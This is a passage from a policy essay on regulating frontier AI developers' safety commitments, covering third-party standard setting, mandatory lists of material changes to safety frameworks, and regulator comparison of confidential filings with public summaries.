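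Having someone else write the standards and run the tests could avoid this trade-off. In the United States, a non-profit board supervised by a federal regulator writes the accounting rules that auditors check companies against. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, have proposed that governments set the goals for AI safety and license competing private bodies to work out how to test for them. This system would need safeguards against the problem in Gujarat, since developers could otherwise pick the most lenient body. The policy writer Dean Ball argues that AI is changing too quickly for lawmakers to choose the right technical standards, and considers SB 53's flexibility a strength. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) also describes a lack of stable scientific consensus in the field. The pace of change and lack of consensus are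 good reasons not to write detailed tests into law, but they don't justify letting companies choose the standards themselves.

### Listing every change

Zhu proposes a more modest rule, which would require developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. SB 53 requires developers to explain why they changed a framework. The EU code's changelog must also explain how it changed, but a company could probably satisfy that requirement with a line as vague as Microsoft's "adjusting the update cadence". Under Zhu's rule, Microsoft would have had to name the commitment it had loosened.

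A redline that marks every edit would largely meet this duty with almost no extra work. But a company could bury an important change among hundreds of punctuation corrections, and a redline doesn't always show whether a commitment became stronger. Adding a short list of material changes would help with both problems, though someone would still have to decide what is material, a term that SB 53 uses without defining. Old versions must also stay available. Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders can't check whether the changelog is complete.

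Under this rule, a company could still weaken its promises, but it could no longer do so unnoticed. The rule would also be much easier to introduce than a new system of auditors. The EU's AI Office could start without any new law, since it already receives every update from companies that signed the code.

### What only the regulator sees

Some information is too sensitive to publish. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers publish summaries of how they use models internally and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. The public might learn that a model writes code and generates training data, for example, while the regulator learns how long it works unsupervised and how many of its changes a person reviews. This would protect trade secrets and avoid giving attackers a guide to the company's safeguards. It could also keep rivals from learning how much computing power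 the company devotes to AI research and speeding up their own work in response.

The FDA had the results of failed antidepressant trials in confidential filings all along, but no one corrected the rosier picture in the journals until researchers compared it with the filings. An AI regulator would need to routinely compare developers' confidential filings with their public summaries, and have the power to announce when a summary was misleading.

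A developer might reply that readers shouldn't judge any single document alone. When a framework, a system card, a risk report and quarterly filings all describe the same model, a company that wants to hide a bad result has to keep it out of every one, and a slip in one will expose the others. This argument is reasonable when the documents cover the same facts and one person can read them all. Merck, for instance, found it hard to defend its published articles on Vioxx once lawyers and researchers could compare them with its internal analyses.

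But if each document covers something different, a company with more documents has more places to put its commitments. To trace the security-audit commitments that Anthropic moved out of its scaling policy, a reader would have had to know that the compliance framework existed, find it, and compare it with an old version of the policy.
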